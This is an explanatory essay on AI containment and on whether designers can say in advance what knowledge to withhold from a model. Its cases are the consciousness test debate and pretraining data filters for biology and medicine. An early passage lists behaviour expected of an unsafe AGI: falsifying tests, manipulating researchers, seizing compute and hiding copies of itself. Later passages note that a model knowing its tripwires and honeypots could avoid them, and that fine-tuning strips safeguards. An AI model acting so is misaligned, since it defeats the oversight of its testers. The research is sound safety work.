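# Containment of AI systems: can designers specify in advance what knowledge to restrict?

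## What containment withholds from an AI system, and why

Containment means keeping an AI system in an environment that limits what it can learn about the world and how it can affect the world. Some writers call this boxing or confinement. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) defined the "AI confinement problem" in response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had raised the idea of "leakproofing" the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence.

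In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) described containment as a set of barriers against the behaviour of an unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as a person. They expected an unsafe AGI to falsify its test results, manipulate its researchers, take over more computing resources and leave dormant copies of itself in the firmware of nearby machines. They did not think the barriers would hold forever, but they thought containment would give researchers time to test a system and work on safer designs without the test itself doing harm. In *The AI containment problem*, an essay for general readers, Yampolskiy also considers secure long-term confinement unlikely.

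Containment limits an AI system in two directions. Outward limits restrict what the system can say or do, for example with a firewall, a machine with no network connection, or a rule that it may answer only yes or no. Inward limits restrict what it can learn from its training text, the pages it can open or the people who run it. Inward limits can support outward ones, since a system that has read the manual for its own sandbox is better placed to get out of it. A log may show an outward failure when it happens, but an inward failure can leave no trace until the system uses what it has learned, and unplugging the machine does not remove that knowledge. Designers have the most to specify for inward limits, because anyone withholding knowledge usually has to say which knowledge, whereas an engineer can block a port without considering what might pass through it.

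### Reasons for withholding knowledge

Developers of biological models withhold data because of what a user might do with the trained model. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans. The purpose is to make Evo 2 less helpful to someone trying to design a dangerous virus, not to guard against motives of its own. This knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves vaccine research as well as attacks, so the omission also makes the model less useful to honest users.

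Designers may also want to withhold information that a system could use against its testers. Babcock and colleagues suggest preventing an AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, since personal details would make it easier to devise an attack on them. They also want to hide the details of tripwires, monitors that shut a system down when it behaves suspiciously, because a system that knows where they are can avoid them. The same concern now appears in work on training text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) is mainly about dangerous capabilities, but it mentions filtering out material on AI evaluation as a related direction. Such material includes descriptions of honeypots, which are opportunities to misbehave that testers stage to see whether a model will take them.

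Containment can also protect a test whose result would mean little if the subject had seen the answers. In 2017 Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a purely behavioural test for consciousness in machines. They explained in Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?* that a machine without any experience could use what it knew about human consciousness to pass for conscious. Their remedy was to box the machine and deny it knowledge of the world, above all of conscious experience and neuroscience. The box would have to hold only until the test ended, but it would work only if someone could say beforehand which knowledge would spoil the result. Bishop (2018), in a commentary also titled *Is Anyone Home?*, approached the proposal as a general sceptic that computation can amount to consciousness.

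These purposes have different standards of success. Keeping virology from users helps even if it partly fails, because each missing step slows an attacker down, but it has to last as long as anyone can use the model. The consciousness test requires the system to be ignorant for a much shorter time, but if designers overlook even one source that discusses inner experience, the examiner can't tell whether a good answer came from experience or from reading. Hiding the testers is difficult because every test exposes the system to them, or at least to their questions.

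### How a language model comes to know things

Knowledge enters a present-day language model at several points, which complicates containment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first collect and clean a vast amount of material from across the internet, and at this stage they can remove documents they consider dangerous. In pretraining, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most language models are trained to assign a high probability to whatever comes next in a given stretch of text. When a model makes errors, the training process slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network.

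A language model picks up facts during training because storing them in its weights improves its text predictions. Nobody enters them one by one. The trained model also answers factual questions by prediction, estimating the probability of an answer given the question. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) treats pretraining as the main stage at which models acquire knowledge.

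The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on smaller, chosen datasets or with rewards for good outputs. It seems to be a poor way to add facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews research suggesting that models learn new facts slowly at this stage, sometimes invent more answers as a result, and may mostly be learning to retrieve what they stored during pretraining. What fine-tuning does add can be one-sided, since training a model on "A is B" at this stage does not teach it "B is A".

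A finished model can also use information it has never stored. It can draw on anything in its prompt, or context, for the length of the exchange, and developers increasingly connect models to tools that bring in more information, such as web browsers and memory files. Stored and supplied knowledge can conflict, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that the phrasing of a question can substantially alter how far a model relies on what it memorised. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models on text without dual-use biology and found that the models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt. A designer who filters the training data but then gives the system a search engine has therefore restricted only one of several sources of information.

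### Data, knowledge, capability and propensity

Discussions of withheld knowledge often use these four words interchangeably. Data are the items that developers feed into training, such as documents, images and genomes. Developers can count, search and delete them. Knowledge is harder to identify. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* defines a language model's knowledge as its capability to produce factual outputs for inputs about the real world. On that definition, people can only find evidence of a model's knowledge in what it does, because there is no entry to look up.

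Capability is a broader term than knowledge. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it can perform them. Helping a user fix a failed laboratory procedure, for instance, takes facts, planning and some ability to spot mistakes. A system could have learned to plan and spot mistakes from text that has nothing to do with laboratories.

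Propensity, in the informal definition of *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), is what a system tends to do, where capability is what it can do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group, and so produces worse assignments than it is able to. They also put the difference in mathematical form. In a standard model of test-taking, a system of capability θ succeeds at an item of difficulty *b* with probability

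$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, running from 0 to 1, and *a* sets how steep it is. More capability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

and the result is a hill. Here θ stands for the strength of the tendency, success is likely only while it lies between the lower limit *b<sub>l</sub>* and the upper limit *b<sub>u</sub>*, and *A* scales the top of the hill to 1. One of their items offers a choice of 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a probability of 50%, or 500 dollars with a probability of 1%. The 30-dollar gamble is worth the most on average, and a system can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless.

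O'Brien and colleagues speculate that removing documents from the training text can suppress precise facts, which come from a small share of that text, but not tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing anything in particular.

Data are the only one of the four that a designer can delete directly, but removing a document does not guarantee that the model will lack the knowledge it contains. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish observed information, the individual items in a model's training data, from latent information, the patterns that the model learns across many items. A developer can completely remove an observed item by training a new model from scratch without it, at great expense, but this does not guarantee that the latent information is removed. Even if a developer deletes every occurrence of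 a phone number, a model that has learned what phone numbers look like may still produce it.

Bogen and colleagues' longer example is Spiderman. If a developer removes every copyrighted picture of him that anyone can find, photographs of people in Spiderman costumes may well remain. Also removing comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form might work, but it would take out a great deal that nobody meant to remove. The concept "Spiderman" doesn't determine where the developer should stop between the two. They also have a real case, an image generator called CommonCanvas. Its training data held no in-copyright images of Mickey Mouse, who appeared only in personal photographs, but the model can still generate him.

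### Light, medium and heavy containment

How much effort a team will put into containment depends on what it thinks it is building. Babcock and colleagues therefore sorted containment into levels, largely by how much each burdens the researchers working under it. They expected most teams, particularly those racing competitors, to refuse burdensome measures, and they criticized earlier work for concentrating on the most burdensome kind.

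| Level | Who would use it, and at what cost | Examples | How it withholds knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Teams that expect to stay short of human-level AI; only simple and convenient measures | Network firewalls, software sandboxes, hardware virtualisation | Researchers avoid supplying sensitive material, perhaps with the help of a content filter |
| Medium | Teams that may be dealing with human-level AI; modest costs, within the same order of magnitude | Outside supervision in real time, specialised hardware, no build-up of information about researchers between runs | The system interacts only with a virtual environment or a narrow domain that holds few clues about the outside |
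| Heavy | Teams that assume a superintelligent system; very high costs | A few yes/no answers in shuffled order, computation that stays encrypted throughout, a data centre in a very inaccessible place | All of the system's computation runs inside a virtual world, with a proof that nothing significant about the outside follows from it |

They doubted that anyone could obtain the proof in the bottom row. The entries in the last column also change in kind as containment gets stricter. Light containment depends on a list, because somebody has to decide which material is sensitive before a filter or a careful colleague can keep it out. The stricter levels are meant to avoid the need for a list by giving the system a different world to learn from.

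Babcock and colleagues saw a problem with listing what to withhold. In most computer security, they write, it is fairly clear which information is sensitive. A bank knows that it must protect passwords and account records. With an AGI it is much less clear, because anything that helps the system understand what stands in its way could count. Their examples begin with personal information about the researchers, books on psychology and salesmanship, and manuals for the hardware and software that the system runs on. A somewhat more capable system could learn psychology from novels and something about its surroundings from physics, and one that could run experiments might not need the books at all. A safe system also needs some of the sensitive information. Value learning, in which an AI learns what people want, requires information about human preferences, which is also useful for manipulating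 people.

They did see one advantage over ordinary secrecy, since researchers control everything a contained system learns from. That was easier to believe in 2017, when they could point to DeepMind's Atari-playing program as a system already confined to a small, closed environment. It is harder to believe of a model pretrained on text from across the internet, because developers still choose the training text but cannot read it all.

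Views differ on whether designers can specify what knowledge to withhold from an AI system before they have built or studied it. One view is that they can't, because whether a piece of knowledge matters depends on what an unfamiliar system could do with it. Developers who filter training data reply that some subjects, such as dangerous virology, can be defined well enough for a filter to work. Others would limit the channels through which information reaches the system, regardless of topic. The remaining approach is to start the system under strict limits, test it, and adjust the limits according to the results, rather than settle everything beforehand.

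## The case that the restricted knowledge cannot be listed in advance

The debate over Schneider and Turner's consciousness test contains the clearest statement of the claim that nobody can list the restricted knowledge in advance. A single overlooked source could spoil the test.

### The Schneider–Turner test

Schneider and Turner's AI Consciousness Test (ACT) starts from the observation that nearly every adult can follow a story in which two minds swap bodies, as in the film *Freaky Friday*, or a mind outlives its body, whether or not they think such things happen. In Scientific American, Schneider and Turner argued that people grasp these ideas easily because they know what it is like to have experiences. They argued that something with no experience at all would find the ideas extremely hard, much as a person deaf from birth could hardly appreciate a Bach concerto.

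The examiner asks the machine increasingly difficult questions in ordinary language, starting with whether it thinks of itself as anything other than its physical self. The next questions are about body swaps, ghosts and life after death. Schneider's example in Big Think's *Artificial You* is reincarnation, which people can vaguely understand without believing in it. At a higher level, the machine has to reason about philosophical questions such as the "hard problem" of why physical processes should come with any experience. At the highest level, the examiner checks whether the machine invents a concept of this kind with no human ideas to work from.

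Schneider and Turner regard passing the test as sufficient evidence of consciousness, but not as necessary. An infant or an animal may well have experiences but would still fail because it lacks language. Failing therefore leaves the question open, and the test's value depends on nothing being able to pass without experience.

One way a machine could learn about consciousness is by reading about human experience, so Schneider and Turner wanted to box the machine and cut off its internet access. They also singled out neuroscience because a superintelligent machine might infer from neurophysiology that humans are conscious, and then use that conclusion to mislead them.

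### Bishop's objection

Bishop makes his objection in a few lines of a short commentary. With the steps he leaves implicit written out, it goes like this:

1. A pass is sufficient evidence of consciousness only if the machine could not have assembled its answers from what it had learned about human experience.
2. Cutting off the internet does not ensure this, because the machine may already have the knowledge.
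3. The testers must therefore withhold the knowledge itself, and to do that they must identify, before the test, precisely which knowledge to withhold.
4. Nobody has a way of identifying it precisely.
5. Conclusion: nobody can be sure that a pass is sufficient evidence of consciousness.

The second premise comes from one of Bishop's reviewers, who observed that boxing adds nothing to the argument if the testers load the whole World Wide Web into the box before disconnecting the machine. This case was hypothetical in 2018, but present-day language models come close to it because they are trained on large amounts of text from the web.

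The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which is also the one Bishop supports least. He calls identifying the knowledge a problem but doesn't argue that it is unsolvable. His separate objection, that a machine could also pass by merely looking up stored answers to the examiner's questions, would hold even if the testers had a perfect list.

Pittman and Hanks (2020), in *Detecting Synthetic Phenomenology in a Contained Artificial General Intelligence*, carried Bishop's point over to containment in general. They wanted to know how anyone could detect experience in an AGI that was already behind a barrier. The people outside probably can't interact with it directly, and the system can't get information about anything outside. Pittman and Hanks concluded that the testers have to work out what to restrict *a priori*, by reasoning alone. (They also credit Bishop with proposing the ACT.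 Schneider and Turner proposed it, and Bishop criticised it.)

Pittman and Hanks make a stronger claim than Bishop. His "a priori" may mean only "before the test", which would let testers learn from earlier machines or from a smaller copy of the same one. Pittman and Hanks rule out learning from the contained system itself, because the barrier that restricts it also blocks the testers' instruments. That follows if the barrier is nearly total. But they list all-or-nothing containment among the field's unproven assumptions, and developers of language models routinely question their systems. Where testers can interact with a system, they don't have to write the list of restricted knowledge from reasoning alone, although they must still write the first version before they have seen what the system can do with its knowledge.

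### Drawing up the list

Trying to write the list for the consciousness test provides some of the support for the fourth premise that Bishop left out. Schneider's 2019 book *Artificial You* includes sample questions for the test. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, quote the first: "Could you survive the permanent deletion of your program?" The examiner then asks what the machine would think if it learned that this was going to happen. Suppose a team wants to ensure that no machine can answer well just because it has read the right things.

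The team first deletes neuroscience, psychology and the philosophy of mind. But much of a novel is about what things are like for somebody, and any shelf of novels will have characters who dread death or wonder whether some part of them will survive it. So the team deletes novels too, and then memoirs, poems, plays and most religious writing for the same reason.

The remaining material is drier, such as manuals, contracts, recipes, news reports and medical leaflets. But a leaflet about a painkiller describes where it will hurt and for how long, restaurant reviews describe how food tastes, and a court case can depend on how things seemed to a witness. All of these texts would help a machine talk as if it were conscious, even though nobody wrote them to explain consciousness. To remove what they have in common, the team has to move from deleting topics to deleting ordinary words, such as "hurt",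 "seem", "feel", "afraid" and "want".

A machine denied any idea of death and any words for emotions can no longer take the test. It can't make sense of "survive", and if it really would be frightened of deletion, it can't say so. Udell and Schwitzgebel themselves say that the machine needs terms for the reactions a conscious being might have, such as fear or sadness.

Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, reaches much the same conclusion about language models. She argues that leaving the word "consciousness" out of the training text would not be enough, because designers would also have to remove every mention of subjective experience, thinking, understanding, reasoning and perception. A model trained on the remaining text would not learn human knowledge at all.

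So the list is either too short, which lets a machine without experience fake its answers, or too long, which leaves even a conscious machine unable to understand the questions. Udell and Schwitzgebel call the region between the two an "epistemic sweet spot". A machine in that region could talk intelligently about a film in which two people swap jobs but would struggle with one in which they swap bodies.

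A little notation helps to show when such a region exists. Let *Q* be the knowledge that a machine needs in order to understand the questions and answer them, and let *K* be all the knowledge the testers leave it with. Call a set of knowledge *F* a faking set if a machine without experience could pass by using it. A sound test then requires

$$Q \subseteq K \quad \text{and} \quad F \nsubseteq K \ \text{ for every faking set } F.$$

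The testers can make the test sound by giving the machine exactly *Q*, unless *Q* contains a faking set, in which case no choice of *K* will work. A sound test is therefore possible only if a machine without experience could not pass the test using the language of the questions alone. Nobody has shown whether it could.

The notation also shows why the list is hard to write. A faking set is a combination of items, none of which has to look suspicious. A team checking one item at a time could approve "survive", "delete" and "sad" without noticing what a machine might do with all three. The sets also depend on the machine, since a more capable one may need less knowledge. A list long enough for one system may be too short for the next, and a team writing in advance doesn't yet know how capable its system will be.

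Making the list of restricted knowledge too short is worse than making it too long, because a short list may lead the testers to declare a machine conscious when it isn't. Too long a list only wastes their time, since the machine fails and failure isn't evidence against consciousness. A careful team would therefore err toward deleting too much, and accept that many of its tests will be inconclusive.

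### The same dilemma in value learning

Developers who restrict an AI's knowledge for safety can't freely delete more than necessary, because they still want the system to be useful. Babcock and colleagues encountered this problem with value learning, since facts about what people want also help in manipulating them. For instance, to look after an elderly patient well, a system should know that she worries about being a burden to her daughter, but a swindler could use the same fact to exploit her.

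In the notation above, *Q* is now whatever a system needs to know about people to serve them, and a faking set is a set of facts that is enough to manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues allowed that some subset of information about preferences could be enough for developing value learning but not enough for social engineering, which means tricking people into granting access. For example, a system might learn from the pooled choices of thousands of strangers and never see anything about the few people who operate it.

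They did not count on finding such a subset. They expected value learning to weaken any defence that relies on hiding information, and thought other kinds of measures would have to compensate. They left the definition of sensitive information to later researchers, and noted that intuitions about how much a system can learn from a body of text may be unreliable. Even with a good definition, a researcher might accidentally give the system sensitive material contained in a larger dataset.

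Designers have more room for compromise in containment than in Schneider and Turner's consciousness test. Knowing a little about what people fear makes a system only slightly better at manipulating them, and operators can add other defences, such as requiring a second person to approve any unusual request. The examiner in that test has no other defence, because the machine's answers are the only evidence.

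### Schneider's later version, and a criticism that survives a perfect list

The 2017 article would have denied the machine "any" knowledge of the world, but Schneider's 2019 book would only keep it from gaining "too much". She also chose sample questions that avoid words such as "consciousness", "soul" and "mind", so that the examiner would not reveal what the test was looking for.

Restricting only "too much" knowledge makes the test possible to take, since a machine with no knowledge of the world could hardly hold a conversation. But a ban on all knowledge was the only form of the restriction that needed no list. Under the looser rule, somebody has to decide how much is too much, which is the decision Bishop was asking about. Udell and Schwitzgebel find the book noncommittal on this point.

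Another defence is to treat a pass on the ACT as only one piece of evidence, so that a few leaks of restricted knowledge matter less. *How to Catch an AI Zombie*, Schneider's chapter on the subject, presents the ACT as one of several tests in a provisional framework. But the other tests may give different results. One of them rests on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system integrates information. Bishop points out that two leading supporters of the theory doubt that any classical digital computer could be conscious. A machine running on such a computer might therefore pass the ACT and fail the other test, regardless of what it had read.

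Udell and Schwitzgebel think the test fails even if testers can restrict the right amount of knowledge. Someone happy to call a machine conscious because it talks like a conscious being doesn't need the test. Those who do need it suspect that a machine could have the wrong kind of internal structure for consciousness and still act convincingly as if it were conscious. If a boxed machine passes, there will be some mechanical account of how it produced its answers. For example, it may have linked deletion with not surviving, not surviving with death, and death with sadness, and so replied that it would be sad to be deleted. A sceptic has no more reason to see consciousness in that process than before the test.

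Udell and Schwitzgebel call this the "audience problem". It seems to me more serious for the ACT than the missing list, because no improvement to the list would solve it. They still see value in boxing a machine and questioning it, particularly if researchers also examine how it arrives at its answers.

### Testing models that have already read about experience

Language models have made this a practical problem. In a conversation, Google's LaMDA generated claims that it was aware of its own existence and felt happy or sad at times, and a Google engineer argued that it was sentient. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that LaMDA had been trained on a huge amount of text in which people discuss consciousness. He stressed that Schneider and Turner's test requires a system without such training, and asked whether anyone could build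 a language model without it. *The Functionalist Case for Machine Consciousness*, a forum essay sympathetic to the idea of conscious AI, also concedes that present models are not boxed in as the test requires. In *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, Schneider herself holds that chatbots such as ChatGPT are not conscious, though she thinks some other existing systems are serious contenders.

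Most recent experiments use existing models and try to get around what they have read, with conflicting results. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) used prompts that directed a model to keep focusing on its own processing, without mentioning consciousness, and ran 50 trials per model in each condition. Models from three families tended to report experiences, the newer and larger ones generally more often. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described "a faint hum of cognitive activity", but under a comparison prompt it denied having any direct subjective experience. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) tried many question wordings on the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families and found that the models tended not to report experience. It also trained three kinds of classifier on the models' internal activity to check whether the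 denials were untruthful, and found no clear evidence that they were.

Neither result shows where the words come from. According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a model could produce the language of experience by drawing on human self-description in its pretraining data, without anything inside it marking the output as a performance. Even a better lie detector would then find nothing, because the model would not be deceiving anyone, so Bishop's worry would remain.

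In many cases, developers have added a second source of contamination to the enormous amount of human talk about inner life that models had already learned from. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of 115 models that lists the AI model Claude as a co-author, argues that the major laboratories train their models to deny having experiences or preferences. If so, a model's denial of an inner life is no better as evidence than a claim to have one.

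*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) uses most of a set of 3,096 prompts, with responses that either affirm or deny consciousness, to find the direction in a model's internal activity that best separates the two. Adding that direction to the activity pushes the model towards claiming to be conscious. The title reports a side effect, the return of human beliefs and values. If that holds up, it suggests that a model's talk of consciousness is entangled with much else that it has learned from people, which would make it harder to list in advance what to restrict.

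### Attempts to train a system without talk of consciousness

The direct way to answer Chalmers's question would be to train a system on text that never mentions consciousness. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, described such an experiment in Stanford eCorner's *A Test for AI Consciousness* (2023). Teachers would spend perhaps years training an AI on mundane material, such as "here is a ball" and "here's a castle", and would mention only the most superficial aspects of their own experience. Then someone would explain to the AI what people mean by consciousness. If it replied that it had been feeling the same thing all along and hadn't known how to put it, Sutskever would find that convincing. He said nobody could run the experiment yet, because it needs an AI that learns very quickly from much less data.

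Unlike a filter, which removes listed material from everything available, Sutskever's proposal has teachers start with nothing and add only listed material. This matters for Bishop's objection because the teachers know exactly what they have put in, so no forgotten novel can slip through. They still have to judge whether the approved material is harmless. *Ilya Sutskever's test for AI consciousness*, a commentary that welcomes the idea, asks where the AI would have learned the words "feeling" and "know", which it uses in the imagined reply to say that it has been feeling something and didn't know how to articulate it. It may have learned them from the teachers' superficial remarks about their experience, in which case somebody has to decide how superficial those remarks must be.

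*Pretraining an LLM without mentions of consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers the idea for language models, which are trained on a huge body of existing text. One commenter argues that a filter strong enough to remove the structure of human narration would substantially change the text the model learns from, but that a lighter filter would make it hard to defend the claim that the model has seen nothing about consciousness or anything like it.

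The comment also supports a suggestion that I think is the most useful reply to Bishop so far. Before removing consciousness, researchers should first remove another concept, such as love, and see how readily a model recovers it from the remaining text, as a baseline. If the model recovers consciousness no more readily than the other concept, the recovery is not a sign of inner experience. A large difference in favor of consciousness would need explaining. The comparison can use incomplete lists of what to remove, as long as both are incomplete to a similar degree. Debt or chess would seem a better choice than love, however, because a being with feelings might recover love for the same reason that it recovers consciousness.

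Šekrst tried a simpler approximation using WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, on the grounds that it had seen less subjective and social material than a model like GPT-3. When asked whether anyone survived the Titanic, it gave a plain factual answer, which she took to support the view that human-sounding replies come from human-sounding data. This is a weak test of the question at issue, for reasons she mostly gives herself. Wikipedia has articles on consciousness, and the model cannot respond to a prompt or generate new text, so it would not report an experience even if it had one.

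In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) went furthest by using no human text. They trained two software agents by trial and error on a task that required cooperation. Each agent could observe only its own state but needed to know its partner's. The two could communicate only with a vocabulary of seven symbols, in episodes of ten steps. The agents began with no language, no symbol for "I" and no component designed to represent themselves. Wu and Xiao rejected language models because a model's use of "I" might merely reflect a statistical regularity picked up from people.

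Given the task and the design, Wu and Xiao expected the agents to send messages about their own states and to track those states over time. The agents did both, but they also developed a circuit that Wu and Xiao had not expected, which detected when the message echoed back to them differed from the one they had meant to send. Because the researchers had supplied the echo, the agents might only have learned to use an input that was there for them, so Wu and Xiao ran several controls. In one, the feedback line carried a symbol that the same agent had sent in a different episode, which kept the statistics of the feedback the same but broke its connection with what was happening.

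The researchers do not claim that the agents experience anything. They describe the agents' exposure to human language as minimal rather than zero, because people designed the environment, the agents and the rewards. Still, this is about as close as anyone has come to a system that could not have copied its self-reference from human writing. The approach withholds nearly all human language instead of a short list of topics, so an examiner could not ask these agents about reincarnation or anything else in the ACT.

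### How much the objection proves

Bishop's objection succeeds against the claim it was aimed at. Schneider and Turner said that passing would be sufficient evidence of consciousness, and without a guarantee that the list is complete, they can't have that. It does not follow that an incomplete list is useless. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the difference plain. If *C* is the hypothesis that the machine is conscious, then

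$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } C \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid C)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}.$$

If the box contains the whole web, a capable machine will pass whether or not it is conscious. The first fraction on the right is then close to 1, so a pass does not meaningfully change the odds that the machine is conscious, as Bishop's reviewer said. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a partial list cuts the chance of passing to 20% for a non-conscious machine and 60% for a conscious one. A pass then triples the odds that the machine is conscious, even though one in five non-conscious machines still passes.

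Nobody knows the real numbers. To measure how often non-conscious machines pass, testers would need machines that everyone agrees are not conscious, or a comparison of the kind suggested for love. Udell and Schwitzgebel's sceptic would put the 20% much higher, however good the list was. Whether anyone can check that a restriction has held is a wider problem.

The objection is strongest when a single leak can ruin the result and the system needs the forbidden knowledge, or something very close to it, to do its job. The consciousness test meets both conditions. Value learning meets the second but only partly meets the first, because the harm grows with how much the system knows and other defences can prevent some of it. Keeping dangerous virology from a chatbot's users meets neither condition very well, because a partial filter still slows an attacker and the model can help nearly all its users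 without knowing how to make a virus spread faster.

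## The case that a topic can be defined well enough to filter out

A training data filter can miss some dangerous documents and still be useful if software can recognise most of the text on a bounded subject, and if it is difficult to teach that subject later to a model that never saw the text. Supporters of filtering therefore don't need a complete list of dangerous documents.

Supporters mostly have open-weight models in mind, whose weights anyone can download and change. Nobody can recall the copies or watch what people do with them. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous questions, but the knowledge stays in the weights. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of text. If the model never acquired the knowledge, the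 attacker has to teach it, and researchers can measure how much further training that takes.

### Removing documents

O'Brien and colleagues used a harmless subject as a proxy for a dangerous one. They took it from WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions written by experts about biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. The questions come with 24,453 documents on the same topics, for researchers who want to make a model forget those topics.

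The filter has two stages. For the first, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model draw up a blocklist of key terms from those documents. Software then searched every training document for the terms and passed those containing fewer than two. About 91.6% of the general web documents passed this way. In the second stage, a small model called a classifier scored how likely each flagged document was to contain restricted biology, and the filter rejected those above a chosen score. The researchers had trained the classifier on 198,184 examples of restricted biology, ordinary biology and general text. Because it processed only the flagged documents, running it took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model on the filtered data.

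A classifier is useful for checking the documents a blocklist flags, because a harmless news story can easily contain two blocked terms. In the more specialised part of the training text, the blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents. The classifier cleared nearly half of these, which left 4.96% of all documents in this part to remove.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text. One model's training text was unfiltered. For the strictest filter, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocked terms, preferring to remove too much rather than too little. This removed 8.42% of the general web text and 9.36% of the specialised text. They used a little of the remaining text twice so that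 the filtered models got as much training as the unfiltered one.

The filtered models scored no better than chance on the restricted subject when the test did not let them compare the possible answers. The usual multiple-choice version is easier to score well on without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in general knowledge, reading comprehension or common-sense reasoning.

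To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the filtered models on the restricted documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly broke one of those added safeguards, but taught the filtered models nothing about the restricted subject.

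O'Brien and colleagues don't claim this is enough. They point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra expense. They expect good training data to be harder to get, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and documents on a truly dangerous subject would take rarer expertise.

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the models could use information in their prompts. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models each question with and without its abstract. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a subject, stopped both kinds of model from using the abstract. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers fine-tuned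 a model on the restricted documents and also supplied the abstract.

The researchers offer some reassurance, since a person whose search tool can find dangerous text could read it without the model. This is less reassuring if the model understands the text much better than the person does. The researchers also see a use for the weakness that a filtered model can still draw on text it retrieves. A company that keeps its weights private could connect the model to a dual-use database for trusted users only.

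### Removing words

Deleting whole documents is imprecise, because a cookbook may have a paragraph on food poisoning and a medical paper may spend half its length on statistics. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. They used medicine as a proxy for restricted knowledge and wanted their models to lose it while keeping biology. In their collection of educational web pages, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore leaves many medical passages in place and removes a lot of non-medical text.

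Filtering tokens requires labels for individual words, and none existed. To create them, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They selected 600 features that a language model had described as medical and labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with some medical activity, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only the last word. With these labels they trained a small classifier that uses the text on both sides of a token, because only the context shows whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security.

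They filtered tokens in two ways. In one, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder took their place. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured each model's loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts a text. If a filtered model trained with computing power *C<sub>f</sub>* reaches a certain loss on medical text, and an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with *C<sub>b</sub>*, then

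$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with tokens replaced predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. When documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

Predicting medical text is different from practising medicine, but the filtered models also scored near chance on questions from two medical examinations. When the researchers asked whether lung cancer can be cured, one model generated a reply that it can, with advice to clean the lung regularly and keep it out of sunlight. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but did not lower them in subjects further from medicine.

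Rathi and Radford also checked whether a model that lacked the restricted knowledge would be harder to control, since it might not recognise the questions it should refuse. The models with placeholders learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model needs only to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But such a model is poor at distinguishing one withheld subject from another, so a developer could not easily teach it to refuse some medical topics and attempt others.

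### What a filter's errors amount to

Even a very accurate filter makes a large number of mistakes when it reads enough text. Suppose that a developer has 100 million documents, of which 0.5% are restricted. The filter has a recall of 99%, so it catches 99 in every 100 restricted documents, and a false-positive rate of 2%, so it wrongly flags 2 in every 100 harmless ones. Then

$$\text{missed} = 100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.005 \times 0.01 = 5{,}000,$$

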